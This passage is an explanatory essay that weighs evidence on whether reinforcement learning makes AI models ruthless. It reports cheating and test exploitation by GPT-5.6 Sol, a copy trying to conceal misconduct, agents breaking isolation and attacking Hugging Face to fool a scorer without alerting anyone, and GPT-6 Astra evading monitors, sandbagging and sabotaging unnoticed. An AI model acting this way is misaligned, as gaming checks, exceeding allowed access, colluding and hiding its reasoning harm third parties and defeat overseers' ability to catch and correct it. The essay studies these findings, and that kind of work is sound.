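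An earlier experiment found something similar without RL. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The trained model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but with requests in which users said they needed it to teach a computer security class. That model did not become harmful in general.

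These experiments support the earlier point that rewarding one behaviour can strengthen different motives, and they suggest that developers can influence the motive through what they tell the model about the task. But the researchers inferred the motives from how the models behaved elsewhere, so they couldn't have distinguished an honest model from a calculating one that behaved well in all their tests. A model that has been given permission to cheat also becomes very practised at it, and developers still have to make sure that it doesn't cheat for users who haven't allowed it.

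### Cheating on tests in 2026

Newer models sometimes cheat without any such preparation. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

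METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted them as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these figures as a reliable measurement, but they show that a scorer that missed every cheat would have given Sol an estimate more than 20 times as high as one that counted cheats as failures. If the tests used in training also miss cheating, RL will strongly favour it.

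This bears on the first condition, because it suggests that RL can strengthen cheating in a model that discovers cheats by itself. The motive is less clear than the act. A model might cheat in this way because it wants a high score, or because it has a collection of habits for getting programs past tests. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. These incidents bear on the fourth condition, that motives stay hidden. They come closer to revealing a motive, since hiding evidence makes sense only if somebody might look for it. METR was partly reassured, because fairly open misconduct suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since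 they might have learned to avoid detection. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that work on their own with software tools. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the others were copies of Sol.

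According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. It found instead that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed. The designers estimate that 30–40% of the exercises have this problem.

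For 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, METR had an AI model classify the reasons in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
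| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The instructions clearly required agents to solve each exercise in one particular way, and many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on scruples. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

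The attack is evidence on the second condition, that the agent knows what serves its goal. The agents believed that a checker would read their records and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had. Instead, they worked for days and attacked another company to get around the imagined check. The third condition, that the agent's calculations are accurate and free, was therefore not met. The agents' mistakes offer little comfort, because their plan still led to an attack.

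The agents' behaviour towards one another is harder to explain. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless its chance was already lost. Many of the volunteers believed they had spoiled their own results, but one still had much of its budget left when it went ahead, after others urged it to. RL that rewards each agent for its own result should also make such sacrifices rarer. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, as one researcher told METR. The agents seldom showed the same willingness to help the people whose systems they were attacking.

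Written reasoning is better evidence of motive than the attack alone, because a model could carry out the same break-in to steal solutions or to study the scorer. But METR relied heavily on Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and could not rule out that Sol's account was misleading. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it does not show which rewards, if any, produced these motives.

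### Whether written reasoning still reveals motives

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI tries not to train its models on whether this text looks acceptable, because that could teach them to hide their intentions. As long as the text reflects how a model chooses its actions, developers can read it to learn about the model's motives.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this view has become less clear in GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model it released in September. Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and has more control over it. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for this control, up from 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage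 unnoticed.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that the model can do so, but a model may have that ability without any motive to use it. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* says that the document OpenAI published with the model also describes tests without such instructions. It predicts that this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer work within a year. OpenAI itself calls the decrease in monitorability substantial, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

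OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misconduct by Astra about half as often as by Sol. Astra may misbehave less, or the monitors may miss more of what it does, which is the possibility METR raised in June. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitors catch 80. They would catch 40 for Astra if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and they still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved in 100 and they caught only 40%.

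The second explanation is less likely for misconduct that leaves visible traces, such as deleting a user's files, because a monitor can see the action whatever the model writes. It is more of a concern when the action looks innocent unless the monitor can also see the reasoning behind it. For instance, poor work on a test could be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to seem less capable.

Changes in model architecture could make the fourth condition easier for a calculating model to meet. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of "looped Transformers". Such a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next piece of text, so it can do more of its computation without putting it into words. The experts Fortune consulted were less worried about Astra than about other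 companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

### How often models do what people want

Incident reports are weak evidence of how common misconduct is, because nobody publishes a report when an agent does its job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give a rate of misconduct across many ordinary attempts in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find training methods that make smaller models behave better. The agents competed for a high score on a shared leaderboard, so they had a reason to cheat.

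The researchers detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 records (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some imitated the test in their training data, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. By comparison, more than 90% of the agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack began went on to join it.

The two rates come from different models, so comparing them cannot establish what caused the difference. The agents' circumstances also differed in ways that probably mattered. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had feasible tasks and knew that a monitor would read their code before they could run it. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and could see hundreds of others cheating. The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only the cheating the researchers caught. The monitor that approved the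 code was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and copies of one model may overlook the same things.

The agents' assignment in this study also provides evidence about the first condition, because they were looking for training that reduces misconduct. They worked on ten failures, including deception and reward hacking, and measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

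If a model tells the truth in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the training has achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise this fraction on three to five tests at once. The researchers combined the fractions by taking their geometric mean, so a method that achieved 0.8 on one of two tests and 0.2 on the other would get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. A method that made no improvement on one test would get zero, however well it did on the others.

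For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This supports the view that a flawed measure does less harm when training has to satisfy several measures with different flaws.

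All these tests measure behaviour, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can detect, so their success doesn't show that the same approach would work on a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. Their results still give Byrnes's critics a starting point, since the harmful behaviour was measurable and fairly easy to reduce. In a further experiment, training on about 2,400 examples brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the ten failures.

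Users' everyday experience is also some evidence. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about ruthless AI reported that coding agents occasionally passed a test by editing it, but far more often wrote code that worked. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer similarly says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Neither gives a rate of misconduct, and users may not notice all of it.

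Byrnes can explain such behaviour without giving up his theory, because he thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people. Whether this explanation works depends on how much RL already contributes to those abilities.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites several papers from 2025 that play down the role of RL. In the best known, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given hundreds.

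An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and RL raises that rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model is clearly better. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99% chance of solving each, while the trained model can solve only the first. RL has made one solution more reliable without adding any that the pretrained model could not find.

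Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar improvements without further training. Their procedure repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the pretrained model assigns a high probability as a whole. On several tests of mathematics, programming and science, it did about as well as RL or better. Venhoff and colleagues, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, adjusted a pretrained model's internal activity at moments when a trained model would, for example, check its work. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models, although they adjusted the activity for only 12% of the pieces of text. They conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

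Other researchers dispute this. Liu and colleagues trained a small model by RL for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt (*ProRL*, 2025). Wen and colleagues (2025) object to how Yue and colleagues counted successes, because a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the models trained by RL stayed ahead of the original models. A commenter under Byrnes's essay added that companies now use more RL, so findings from 2025 may soon be out of date. Byrnes replied to a similar point that the computing power spent on RL is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability comes from it.

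The evidence from 2025 favours Byrnes on short RL training of small models, but is much weaker for long training of large ones. It is also about abilities, whereas the dispute about ruthlessness is about motives. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the model knew how to cheat before RL began, because the researchers had given it documents about cheating, but RL still changed its behaviour a lot. A model can therefore get nearly all its skills from pretraining and still acquire worse motives from RL, so its good conduct may be less secure than Byrnes's account of its abilities suggests.

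### Results that would puzzle Byrnes

As mentioned earlier, three results would confuse Byrnes to differing degrees, though he calls this weaker than changing his mind, since he might find an explanation. None of them is known to have happened so far:

| Result | Would it confuse him? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model by RL alone, without pretraining, and it is not ruthless | Definitely | No such general-purpose model is known |
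| RL makes a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language, and it is not ruthless | Probably | Not in the models described here |
| RL produces results that the pretrained model would have had almost no chance of producing, even with the cleverest sampling | Maybe | Nobody has shown this |

Training a model without pretraining would be the clearest test, but companies have little reason to try it because pretraining gives a model so much useful knowledge at the start. Programs that learned games such as chess and Go purely by playing themselves are not informative here, because they have no opportunity to show concern for anyone.

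METR quotes many pieces of reasoning from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most are still recognisable as English, although the sentences are clipped and full of private jargon. METR's investigators could not always tell what a passage meant, which may be an early sign of drift away from readable English. Astra's reasoning has become less revealing, but OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

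For the third, Byrnes gave 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as an example of a small enough probability. The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't show a probability anywhere near that low. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row more than a quarter of the time, so hundreds of failures are compatible with a modest ability. Calculating the probability of one particular solution doesn't help either. If a solution consists of 1,000 pieces of text and the model gives each an 80% chance, the whole solution has a probability of 0.8¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁷, even if it is quite ordinary. Researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that solve the problem, and most problems have far too many to list.

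Byrnes's critics therefore cannot yet cite any of these results against him. The absence of these results gives him little support, because the conditions for the first two have not arisen and the third is so hard to measure. The second may also become harder to check, because if engineers move more of a model's reasoning out of its written text, that text could stay in plain English even if RL had greatly changed the computation behind it.
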